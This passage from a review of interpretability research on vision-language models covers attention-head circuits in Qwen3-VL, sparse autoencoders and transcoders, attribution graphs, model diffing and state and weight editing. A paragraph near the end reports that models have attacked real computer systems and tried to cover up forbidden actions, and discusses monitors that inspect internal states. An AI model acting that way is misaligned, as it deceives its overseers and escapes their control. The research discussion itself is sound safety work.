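The researchers found no comparable set of heads in the last three models, whose developers froze the vision encoder while training the rest. They suggest that such heads may form only when the encoder is trained together with the language model. Comparing Bunny and Ovis supports this, since both use the same kind of encoder, but their language models also differ. The frozen-encoder models also take images at lower resolution, and the strips had to be squashed to fit. Squashing alone probably doesn't explain the result, because redirection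 worked in InternVL3.5 even though squashing left each panel only two or three tokens wide. "No comparable set" may be too strong for LLaVA-1.5, whose selected heads still redirected nearly three times as many answers as random heads did. Even so, an account based on gaze heads may not apply to the model in which Neo and colleagues studied how objects are named.

*Gaze Heads* proposes a function for a set of attention heads and tests a prediction that could have failed, but it does not explain how these heads come to attend to one panel rather than another. A user who asks about the star in a picture does not say where the star is, so some part of the model has to locate it first.

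### A separate letter for each kind of information

*How VLMs Plan What's Next*, by a team that includes both researchers from the first study, examines this earlier stage. Each image is a strip of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it. The prompt is a question such as "What is the letter inside the star?" followed by "Answer:", so the next token should be the letter. The model answers 98.9% of these questions correctly.

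The researchers patched states from a source run into a target run. The two runs show the same shapes in a different order, with different letters, and ask about different shapes. Here is one such pair:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target run: letter inside the star? | star, T | heart, P | circle, K | square, R |
| Source run: letter inside the heart? | circle, A | square, B | heart, D | star, E |

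Left alone, the target run answers T and the source run answers D. After a patch, the target run's answer shows what the copied state contained:

| Answer | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|
| T | nothing that affects the answer |
| D | the finished answer of the source run |
| K | the location, "panel 3" |
| P | the request, "heart" |
| R | the source picture's layout, with the star in panel 4 |

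If the patch transfers only the location, the model reads panel 3 of its own picture and answers K. If it transfers the request, the model looks for the heart in its own picture and answers P. If it transfers the layout, the model still looks for a star, but it reads panel 4 of its own picture, because that is where the source picture has one, and answers R. A single logit difference could not separate these three cases.

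The first patch copied the whole residual-stream vector at the colon of "Answer:", one layer at a time. Patching any layer up to 20 almost never changed the target run's own answer, T. From layer 23 to 29, the most common answer was K, peaking at 78.6% at layer 24. From layer 30 on, the answer was D in at least 95% of cases. So the last position holds a location before it holds a letter.

### From the question to the letter

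The researchers ranked the heads on 200 pairs to find those responsible, used another 100 to choose how many to keep, and measured the results on 500 new pairs. They identified three groups of heads.

*Binding heads* work at the position of the word "star" and find the panel that matches it. *Relay heads* carry that location to the colon. *Gaze heads* use it to read the letter from the image. The table shows the results of copying one part of these heads' computation from the source run, along with the predicted answers for the pair above.

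| Copied from the source run | Predicted answer | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of 8 heads at "star" | P | 81.0% |
| Image keys read by 8 heads at "star" | R | 83.1% |
| Both of these together | K | 95.0% |
| Outputs of the 16 binding heads at "star" | K | 85.9% |
| Values that the 16 relay heads read at the colon | K | 87.5% |
| Queries of the 32 gaze heads at the colon | K | 74.0% |
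| Image values that the 32 gaze heads read | A | 93.7% |

Random heads from the same layers produced the predicted answer in at most 0.1% of cases.

The first three rows show how a location is computed. A head's query at the word "star" encodes what to look for, and the keys at the visual tokens encode what is in each panel. Swapping the query makes the model search for a heart, swapping the keys makes it search the wrong picture, and swapping both gives the source run's location. Replacing the image values that the binding heads read left the answer unchanged in 95.4% of cases, so those values hardly matter. The binding heads thus pass on where the star is, and the model reads the letter later. In the last row, the gaze heads attend to panel 1 as usual but receive the contents of the source picture's panel 1, so the model answers A.

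Two further experiments tested whether the binding heads affect the answer through the relay heads and the gaze heads. In the first, the researchers changed only the binding heads' outputs in one run, then passed the resulting values, and nothing else, to the relay heads of an untouched run. The location still moved in 89.0% of cases. When they changed the binding heads but gave the relay heads their original values, the model returned to its own answer in 99.8%. In the second experiment, they changed the binding heads but held the gaze heads' queries at their original values, and the model kept its own answer in 98.4% of cases. When they held the queries of random heads instead, the model still switched to the new location in 86.5%.

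These results show that the transferred location acts through the gaze heads, but the model can usually answer without them. When the researchers blocked the gaze heads from the image, 88.2% of answers stayed correct. The tokens between "star" and the colon also held the letter, and the colon could get it from them. Blocking both routes left only 2.6% of answers correct. The model depended much more on the relay heads. Blocking their attention to the text left 7.8% of answers correct, compared with 99.8% for random heads.

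The last step turns visual information into a word. The researchers removed the letters, coloured the shapes and asked which shape had a given colour in English, German, French or Chinese. Copying the gaze heads' outputs from a run with another picture and language made the model name the other picture's shape in 82.0% of cases, but never changed the language of the answer. Copying the outputs of a different set of 16 heads changed the language in 95.3% of cases, but never the shape. The language switch almost disappeared when the researchers held the last three MLPs at their original values, so these MLPs probably combine the concept and the language into a word.

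### Keeping track of a list

A question such as "What is the letter inside each heart?" has several answers, so the model must keep track of which panels it has finished. It could count its answers, store the set of finished panels, or store its position along the strip.

The researchers separated these possibilities with strips of six panels. In the source run, the model had written the letters from panels 2 and 4, each followed by a comma. In the target run, it had written nothing, and panels 1, 2, 3 and 6 contained hearts. They copied the state at the source run's last comma to the colon of the target run. If that state contained "two answers done", the model should skip two hearts and answer from panel 3. If it contained "panels 2 and 4 done", the model should answer from panel 1. If it contained "done up to panel 4", the model should answer from panel 6.

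At layers 13 to 18, the model behaved in 78 to 91% of cases as if it had received a count. At layer 20 it answered from panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, and at layers 20 and 21 it answered from panel 1 in at most 1.2%. The researchers call the stored position a cursor.

The binding heads also set the cursor. In this test, the model had written the letters from panels 1 and 3, and the next heart was in panel 4. At the last written letter, the researchers gave the binding heads the keys from a picture in which that letter was in panel 4. The model then skipped panel 4 in 84.2% of cases, but never did so when the researchers gave those keys to random heads instead. The cursor marks a panel rather than a letter, since the model correctly repeated the letter it had just written in 95.8% of lists where the next matching panel contained the same letter.

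The model then has to choose the next panel. According to the study, it tends to take the nearest unfinished match after the cursor and to favor the right. When the researchers supplied only the third answer, the model continued with the fourth in 64.4% of lists and went back to the second in 34.4%. The choice takes place in layers 20 to 25, but three searches found no small group of heads that makes it, so selection is the least complete step of the account. Zeroing as many as 64 of the best candidate heads left the next letter unchanged in at least 87% of cases.

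The account does help diagnose errors that the model makes without intervention. On strips of ten panels with seven matches, the model wrote 75.8% of lists without a mistake, and its most common mistake was to skip a panel. When it skipped one, the binding heads at the last written letter always attended most strongly to the correct panel, but the gaze heads attended most strongly to the correct next panel in only 25.4% of cases, compared with 95.6% when the model answered correctly. The mistake therefore arose when the model chose the next panel, after it had correctly registered the last one.

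### What this changes about gaze heads

Of the 32 gaze heads that the second study found by patching, 23 are among the 100 that the first study found by their attention. Copying the queries of the 32 heads moved the location in 74.0% of cases, against 64.2% for the earlier 100. The first study chose its heads on comics, which could explain part of the difference, but the top 100 heads still reached only 65.3% when the researchers recomputed the gaze score on the shape-and-letter task.

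The first study found only the heads that read the image, and its method was unlikely to find the heads for the other steps. It measured attention from the last position of the prompt, but the binding heads act earlier, at the word "star", and the relay heads mainly read text rather than the image. The second study identified 18 heads, consisting of the binding heads and a few related ones. Only 3 of them were in the first study's top 100, close to the 1.6 expected by chance. A map of where the model attends while it describes a region does not show which heads selected that region.

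The second study also found a limit on redirecting the gaze heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' queries with ones pointing to a matching panel not yet in the list, the model answered from that panel in 88.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a panel already in the list. Other information, including the record of earlier answers, also determines what these heads read. The first study's intervention bypasses this limit by setting the attention directly.

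### Are these the heads' only jobs?

The names "binding", "relay" and "gaze" describe what the heads do in one kind of task and may not describe what they do in others. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) used a tool they built at Anthropic to examine attention heads in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 on varied text. They concluded that a head's behaviour on varied data rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

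One head was already known to help measure the width of a line of text. On ordinary text, it also connected the two tokens of years such as 1776, and the parts of long words. Another was known to select the answer to multiple-choice questions. None of the text that activated it most strongly contained such a question, and it seemed to find content the model was about to repeat more generally.

A third head looked simple in a controlled test. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed four cities in a country and wrongly included a fifth from abroad. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. On ordinary text, many examples did not fit this pattern, and some were not about places.

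*How VLMs Plan What's Next* contains a similar warning about its own gaze heads. When the researchers replaced the letters in the panels with three-letter words and asked for the word, copying the image values that the 32 heads read transferred the whole word in only 1.4% of cases and the first letter in another 15.8%. When the shapes contained small drawings, copying the heads' outputs transferred the drawn object in 9.8% of cases, and a new search found a partly different set of heads that did so in 86.1%. The 32 heads are therefore better described as reading letters and simple shapes than images in general. The binding heads generalised better, working without a new search when the question named a colour or an object instead of a shape.

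The mechanism also varies between models. Blocking the relay heads changed none of the answers in Qwen3-VL-32B, although the 8-billion-parameter version depended on them. The cursor was clear in the 8- and 32-billion versions, but it accounted for at most 53% of answers in the 4-billion version and 22% in the smallest. Three of the five models from other developers could do the list task, and a cursor appeared in all three.

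### From strips to photographs

The strips make the experiments possible because the researchers know where each answer is and in what order the model will give it. Removing the panel borders made little difference. With shapes scattered over a blank square, the outputs of the same binding heads moved the location in 97.5% of cases. The figure was 96.7% when the shapes were drawn over photographs, although the question was still about the shapes.

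The strictest test used ordinary photographs and questions such as "What animals are in this image?" The researchers kept the 64.4% of cases in which the model first named two labelled objects of different kinds, and named the second again when given the first. When they blocked the comma from attending to the name of the first object, the model repeated that name in 79.6% of lists. Blocking the comma's attention to the colon instead left 98.0% of lists unchanged. At the comma, the gaze heads attended more to the next object than to the one just named in 83.6% of lists. The model therefore seems to use the words it has written to keep track of what it has named, and the gaze heads seem to attend to the next object before the model names it.

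The evidence for binding on photographs is weaker. At the end of the first object's name, the binding heads attended more to that object than to the next one in 85.5% of lists, but random heads from the same layers did so in 69.4%. Blocking attention to the image from both the first name and the comma left the next answer unchanged in 62.7% of cases, compared with 18.2% on the strips. Other positions must have supplied the next object's name, which fits the rerouting that Salazar and colleagues described.

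The order of the answers differs more between strips and photographs. On the strips, the model goes from left to right. On photographs, it named the larger of two objects first in 70.8% of pairs and the left one first in 53.1%, close to chance. So it cannot be listing the objects in photographs by always taking the next match to the right of a cursor. It may move a cursor along some other order, or it may choose by prominence and remember only what it has named.

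The researchers could not use their main test of selection on photographs. On the strips, they found where the model selects the next panel by hiding that panel from the text tokens. When they hid the next object's region in a photograph, 70% of lists stayed the same, because the vision encoder had already spread information about the object to visual tokens outside that region.

The cursor does not seem to be specific to images. When the researchers described the six panels in words instead of showing a picture, copying the state at the comma made the model skip a finished panel in 86% of cases, and 7 of the 16 heads that set the cursor were binding heads. Qwen3-VL may apply a general method for working through lists, which would help explain why it works so cleanly on a row of panels.

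## Breaking activity into features

The account of Qwen3-VL includes specific attention heads at nearly every step but much less detail about the MLPs, which hold most of the backbone's parameters. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so much recent work describes what an MLP does in terms of features rather than individual neurons.

### Why concepts share neurons

The usual explanation for shared neurons is superposition. A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model with more concepts than neurons can therefore represent each concept with its own direction, with small overlaps between them. Each neuron then contributes to many directions.

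Suppose a model has two neurons and three concepts, "cat", "car" and "tree", represented by directions 120 degrees apart. Measuring the state along the "cat" direction gives 1 when only a cat is present and −0.5 when only a car is. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, removes the −0.5, so the car does not register as a cat. If both are present, the measurement is 0.5, half of what it should be, so the arrangement works only when few concepts are active at once. Neither neuron represents a single concept.

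In late 2026 several researchers disputed how common it is for a neuron to have several unrelated jobs. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* suggest that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity) have one main job. The estimate depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, distinguish what activates a neuron from what it adds to the residual stream. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the fourth Gospel (John), and adds "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

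These figures come from text, so they don't show whether neurons are equally readable when a model processes images.

### Rebuilding a state or imitating an MLP

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's state as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. For a state $x$, it computes the features' activities $h$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

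Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |h_i|$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few features are active at once. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy the state perfectly using meaningless features. Some versions replace this term by setting all but the $k$ largest activities to zero.

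A transcoder has the same structure but a different target. It receives the input to an MLP and learns to produce the MLP's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2$$

An autoencoder's feature can show that a state represents the concept "planet". A transcoder's feature describes a step of the computation, because its encoder vector specifies what the feature responds to in the MLP's input and its decoder vector specifies what the feature adds to the output. For example, one feature might respond to a red planet and add a direction that promotes "Mars".

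If researchers replace every MLP with its transcoder, they get a replacement model made of features and the original attention heads. For a single prompt, they then draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the most likely output tokens. They hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at the values from that run, which makes the effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

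$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \; d_s^{\top} J_{s\to t}\, e_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of $s$, $d_s$ is its decoder vector, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ maps a change at $s$ to the resulting change in the residual stream at $t$. If $s$ has an activity of 4 and the rest of the product is 0.5, $s$ contributes 2 to $t$. The edges into $t$ add up to its value before the ReLU.

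Because attention is held fixed, the graph can show that information moved from a visual token to the last position, but not why a head attended to that token. The binding and relay heads in Qwen3-VL determine which token a head attends to, so an attribution graph of the letter task would omit most of what they do.

### Tracing single images in Gemma

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with a 34-layer backbone that receives 256 visual tokens per image. They trained one transcoder per layer on 144,000 passages of text, 144,000 captioned photographs and 72,000 images with questions and answers. Each transcoder has about 164,000 features, of which at most 48 are active at any position.

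A graph starts with up to 7,500 features. The software keeps the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence on the output, and the strongest edges that together account for 98%. This usually leaves fewer than 2,000 features. For each one, people examine the images and texts that activate it most, along with maps of where the vision encoder attended. They name the features, group those that seem to have the same function, and add up the edges between groups. Drawing a simple graph takes 20 minutes on one high-end processor, but collecting the examples for about 1,000 features takes 20 hours.

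One graph traced how the model answered a simple sum shown as a picture, such as 1 + 2. In the middle layers, Yang and colleagues found visual features for the numeral 3 and concluded that the model calculates partly in visual terms. They also found features for mathematical operations in higher layers, and they suggest in their appendix that these perform the addition. A feature for "3" could be part of the calculation or only represent its result, and they acknowledge that their method has difficulty telling the two apart.

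Another graph concerned a picture of a hand with six fingers, which the model miscounted as five. The logit for "6" was no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as 7 or 1. The researchers found a path from the visual tokens through features for a hand and the number five to the answer "5", but no feature for six or for six objects. They had seen features for groups of three objects in other images, so they suspect that the vision encoder did not represent the sixth finger strongly enough, or that the model did not use it.

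The path to "5" is good evidence that the look of a hand promotes that answer. The lack of a feature for six fingers is weaker evidence about the encoder, because the graph keeps only what influences the most likely outputs and could have dropped a feature that promoted only "6". A probe trained to count fingers from the encoder's output would test the explanation directly. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* applies similar tools to cases where a model reports things that are not in the image.

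Yang and colleagues checked their graphs by changing features. To move a feature from its activity $z$ to a chosen value $v$, they added $(v-z)\,d$ to the residual stream, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. In one test, the model was given an image of Mars and the text "This is the planet" to complete. When they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those found in a graph for Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. This shows that the chosen features can control the answer. But the researchers judged such tests by inspecting the outputs and didn't measure how often the intended change occurred.

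### What the replacement model misses

These tests ran on the replacement model, not on Gemma itself. Each transcoder leaves an error, $\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$, which appears in the graph as a separate node with no interpretation. The usual measure of quality, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the average squared error by the variance of the MLP's output. It applies to one layer at a time and does not show whether the answers stay the same after 34 approximations in a row.

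The errors are also uneven. In the early layers, many transcoder features were almost never active, and the researchers could not reliably extract the colours and simple patterns they believe those layers represent. They also found many near-duplicate visual features, perhaps because each layer's transcoder has to represent the same thing again.

Human labelling adds another uncertainty. To interpret the graph for a photograph of a sea otter, Yang and colleagues added 30 more photographs of sea otters to the examples. This made the features easier to name, but it would also make a feature for wet fur look like a feature for sea otters. An image of Mars activated features that the researchers labelled as space shuttles. They interpret this as an association between ideas, but the features might instead respond to something that pictures of planets and shuttles share, such as a black background.

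A plausible label does not even show that the network has learned anything. As Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to social scenes because the analysis didn't correct for the number of tests. The untrained-model control described for probes would therefore be useful here too.

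### When image and text features become shared

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied features in LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5. They began with a single direction for each of the thousand categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Linear probes recovered the category from the average state of the visual tokens about as well as they did from image networks built for such tasks.

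To test whether such directions affect the output, the researchers subtracted one category's average state from another's and added the difference to all visual tokens. When they pushed a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. The intervention worked best in the earlier layers. Directions taken from the category words worked no better than random ones, whether they came from the vocabulary or from the model's text states at the same layer. This is compatible with LatentLens, which matched early visual tokens to text states from *later* layers.

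Rajaram and colleagues also set all the visual tokens to zero from a given layer on. Doing this after layer 12 hardly affected how coherent the descriptions were, so they concluded that the text positions had collected the image information by then. But a coherent description can still be wrong, and Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 still read object tokens in layers 15 to 24. Scoring the descriptions for accuracy might therefore have placed the transfer later.

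To find more features, *Line of Sight* trained sparse autoencoders at five layers on 1.2 million captioned images. Each autoencoder had about 32,000 features, and an average of five were active per token. Raters described what activated a feature in images and in text, and counted it as shared if the two descriptions matched. The proportion of shared features rose with depth. Yang and colleagues similarly found that features combining a visual and a verbal concept emerged around layer 20 in Gemma, although some features for numbers seemed to combine them earlier. Both results depend on people's descriptions, and the raters in *Line of Sight* saw only a few dozen features and neurons per layer.

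The raters found neurons almost as easy to interpret as the autoencoders' features, which fits the recent findings on text. But about 20 features, added together, reproduced most of the effect of a steering direction such as the one for "pizza", while neurons approximated these directions less well. A category may therefore be spread over many neurons even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

When Rajaram and colleagues replaced the states of the visual tokens with the autoencoder's reconstructions, accuracy on three question-answering tests fell only slightly. When they replaced the states at every position, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. They blame the training data, which consisted mostly of captions, whereas the tests were multiple-choice. Five active features per token may also be too few.

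Another common measure makes reconstructions look better. It compares how much the model's prediction loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well, rises with the reconstruction and with the layer set to zero. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction and reaches 12 with zeros, the reconstruction has "recovered" 95% of the loss, because it avoids 9.5 of the 10 points that zeroing adds. But a rise from 2.0 to 2.5 is large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model reduced it to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation.

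### Before and after image training

A feature found in a vision-language model may come from the original language model or from its later training on images. Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, separate these by comparing two autoencoders. Their method, MMDiff, begins with an autoencoder for the language model and continues training it on the vision-language model's states. Because training continues from the same starting point, feature 500 in the first should correspond to feature 500 in the second. The cosine between its two directions shows how far it has turned:

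$$c_f = \cos\left(v_f^{\text{language}},\, v_f^{\text{vision-language}}\right)$$

The researchers used only the states at text positions, which receive image information through attention. The states at visual positions differ so much from those of ordinary text that most features would have changed direction. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026), which takes the same approach, notes that the comparison assumes image training changes particular features rather than rotating the whole space.

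MMDiff takes the 25% of features that turned most and keeps those that respond when an image is present. It then selects features that are active much more often for one kind of question, such as spatial questions like "What is left of the dog?", and discards any that stop responding when a neutral prompt replaces the question. In PaliGemma 2, another Google model, this left about 1,400 spatial features out of 416,000.

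Batra and colleagues tested a feature with direction $v$ by removing that direction from the text positions at every layer, replacing each vector $y$ with $y-(y^\top v)v$. The table shows the average change in PaliGemma 2's accuracy, in percentage points, for several ways of choosing features.

| Features chosen | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
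| The same, and still active with neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| By the full method, including the comparison | −12.3 | −0.1 |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence for comparing models. Without the comparison, the method finds features that the model needs for everything, like the four neurons that made LLaVA-1.5 collapse. The comparison filters these out, probably because such general-purpose features change little during image training.

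The 12.3-point drop is the average for the ten spatial features with the largest drops, so a typical spatial feature has a smaller effect. The researchers also tested each feature on the questions that activated it most. Accuracy fell most, by 30.6 points, on questions about the "right side of" something. Results for ten features in LLaVA-MORE were similar, with an average drop of 10.1 points.

In a safety test, researchers removed features from PaliGemma 2 one at a time. Removing the best feature in each of six categories lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 18 to 28 points, compared with an average of 9.7 points across all 1,061 candidates. Some removals made the model produce broken text instead of a refusal, and the researchers had to filter these out.

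The origin of the features is less certain. When Batra and colleagues removed the same ten spatial features from a version of PaliGemma 2 without the final instruction training, the average drop was only 3.2 points. They conclude that the model mostly acquired these abilities during multimodal training. But the earlier version already had a vision encoder, so the comparison covers a later stage of training rather than the step from language model to vision-language model. They also chose the ten features for their large effect in the final version, so a smaller effect in another version is likely. A feature's direction can also change because the second autoencoder was trained on different text. Continuing to train the first autoencoder on the unchanged language model, with the same questions, would show how much the text alone changes the directions.

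### Complete explanation or useful tools

MMDiff can find a direction that a model needs for "right side of" without explaining how the model works out which side an object is on. Researchers disagree about whether such partial results are an acceptable goal or only a step towards a complete explanation.

The argument for a complete account of a model is that researchers may not know what to look for. Elhage and colleagues, in a 2021 paper quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), compared producing such an account to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Developers and users keep discovering capabilities in models years after training. Unlike a detector for a known problem, a full account could reveal a harmful capability before anybody thought to test for it, and might help to anticipate problems in future models.

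Researchers who want a complete account of a model disagree about which parts to divide it into. Most of the work described here learns features from the model's activity, while some researchers decompose the weights instead. Cammarata argues for studying neurons directly, which would remove the reconstruction error because neurons are the model's own parts. If most neurons are readable, a complete account is more feasible than the field assumed.

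Even if each part of a model is readable, there can be too many parts for a short explanation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that one language model predicted text almost as well when only the strongest 8% or so of its selectable neurons were kept for each token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest. An explanation that lists every neuron needed would therefore get longer as models grow.

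Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking a complete account of how networks work. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. Anthropic's team, which had mainly aimed to decompose networks into interpretable parts and describe how these interact, followed a year later. It now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

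One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so monitors increasingly have to inspect internal states. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. Lindsey's other reason is that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better and already supports monitors that Anthropic runs in production.

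Researchers can also judge a partial tool, such as a monitor, more simply by comparing it with other methods on known cases, without having to explain the whole model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen without any training detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

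For vision-language models, the evidence so far favours the more modest aim. The Gemma graphs required hours of computation and expert labelling for each picture, and still left it unclear whether the encoder had detected a sixth finger. MMDiff's removals had measurable effects and few side effects on the tests used. But a tool's success on known cases cannot show how many unknown ones it misses. That problem was the original reason for wanting a complete account. Lindsey's team does not yet consider its own monitors reliable enough to be the main defence.

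## Editing hidden states and weights

The experiments described so far changed a model's internals to learn how it works. Developers also want to change them to improve the model's output, for example to stop it from mentioning a chair that isn't in the photograph or to teach it the name of a building. They can edit the hidden states during a single run or change the weights permanently.

### Taking an object out of the visual tokens

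ProjectAway, a method from 2024, edits hidden states to reduce object hallucination. According to *iLens* (Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues, 2026), the method makes the image's vectors perpendicular to a direction that represents the unwanted object. Batra and colleagues removed features from the text positions of PaliGemma 2 in the same way.

Suppose "chair" has the direction (1, 0) and a visual token has the vector (3, 4). Removing the "chair" component turns the vector into (0, 4). If "table" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), this edit also reduces the measurement along "table" from 5 to 3.2. Whenever two objects have overlapping directions, removing one weakens the other.

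iLens uses the rest of the model to work out the edit. It is also a lens. To read a state, it runs that state through the remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position, so information about the image can reach the output only through that state. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the correct concept was among the ten highest-ranked words 54.7% of the time, averaged over layers and five visual tasks, compared with 21.1% for the logit lens.

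For an edit, Banayeeanzade and colleagues extend this path to the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Let $S_c(h)$ be the log-odds of word $c$ there, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of all other words. The gradient $g$ shows how $S_c$ responds to small changes in $h$. To reach a target value $S^*$, they change the state to

$$\tilde h = h + \frac{S^* - S_c(h)}{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \epsilon}\; g$$

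where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from $\epsilon$, this is the shortest step that would reach the target if the log-odds changed in a straight line. Raising a word from 5% to 99%, for instance, requires an increase of about 7.5 in log-odds. If the gradient has length 2, the step has length 3.8. To replace one concept with another, the researchers first lower the old word towards 1% and then raise the new one towards 99%. They put the edited state into an ordinary run, with all attention restored, and measure the effect there.

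They tested this on pictures of a single simple object, changing its shape and colour. The score averages the new word's gain and the old word's loss over all layers, so 100% would mean a complete swap at every layer. When only the top-ranked word counted, iLens scored about 50% on OmniGen2, while the best alternative scored under 10%. iLens also beat the alternatives in nearly all comparisons on four other models. Because each picture contained only one object, the test could not show whether editing one object damages another, as in the example of the chair and the table.

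### The smallest change to a weight matrix

To make a change permanent, researchers have to alter a matrix. They often choose the second matrix of an MLP, which maps the long middle vector to a shorter one. This matrix, $W$, takes an input $k$, called the key, and produces an output $Wk$, called the value, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. To change the output to $v$ for one question about one photograph, researchers need a matrix $W'$ that satisfies $W'k = v$ and differs from $W$ as little as possible.

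Let $\Delta$ be the difference $W' - W$, so that $\Delta k = v - Wk$. Each row of $\Delta$, multiplied by $k$, must give the matching entry of $v - Wk$. Many rows would do, but the shortest one points along $k$, because any part perpendicular to $k$ adds length without affecting the product. The row is therefore $k^\top$ times that entry, divided by $k^\top k$. Stacking the rows gives

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

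The added matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single vector. Its effect on any other input $x$ is

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{k^\top x}{k^\top k}\,(v - Wk)$$

Take $W$ as the identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and set $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 1)$. Then

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 1), as intended. The key (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), because it is perpendicular to $k$. But the key (0.8, 0.6), which used to give (0.8, 0.6), now gives (0, 1.4). Its dot product with $k$ is 0.8, so it receives 80% of the change.

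This change may help if (0.8, 0.6) belongs to a rewording of the same question, but it may cause a wrong answer if (0.8, 0.6) belongs to the same question about a different building. The formula gives the same change in both cases because it depends only on the overlap between keys.

### Teaching LLaVA a fact

MultEdit, by Basu and colleagues, applies this idea to an early MLP layer of LLaVA, which they chose on the basis of their patching results. The key is the matrix's input at the last token of the words that refer to the picture, such as "this building". To find the new value $z^*$, they adjust the matrix's output at that position until the model gives the right answer a high probability. They then choose the matrix that minimises

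$$\lVert Wk - z^*\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert W - W_0\rVert^2$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix. The first term rewards producing the new value, and the second penalises changes to the weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W = W_0 + \frac{(z^* - W_0k)\,k^\top}{k^\top k + \lambda}$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, this becomes the rank-one edit above. With $\lambda = 1$, the key (1, 0) in the example would give (0.5, 0.5), halfway between the old output and the new one.

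Basu and colleagues tried MultEdit on about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, mostly about well-known places, people and companies. The average probability of the right answer rose from 0.07 to 0.82, or to 0.76 when they reworded the question. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by 1.5%. The results were similar for rare landmarks. Editing a middle or late layer worked less well.

These tests leave out the risky case, where a similar key needs a different answer. The unrelated questions came from other collections and were worded differently. In an early layer, the key at "this building" may depend more on the phrase itself than on the picture. If so, the edit would also change the answer for photographs of other buildings. Asking the same question about other buildings would have tested this.

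### Removing directions from the weights

A weight edit can also remove information. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Nullu*, used this to reduce object hallucination. They started from photographs with two descriptions each, one accurate and one in which GPT-3.5 had replaced some objects with likely hallucinations. At each layer, they averaged the model's states over each description and subtracted the accurate average from the false one. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, then gave the few directions along which the pairs differed most. With these directions as the columns of $V$, the edit is

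$$W' = (I - VV^\top)\,W$$

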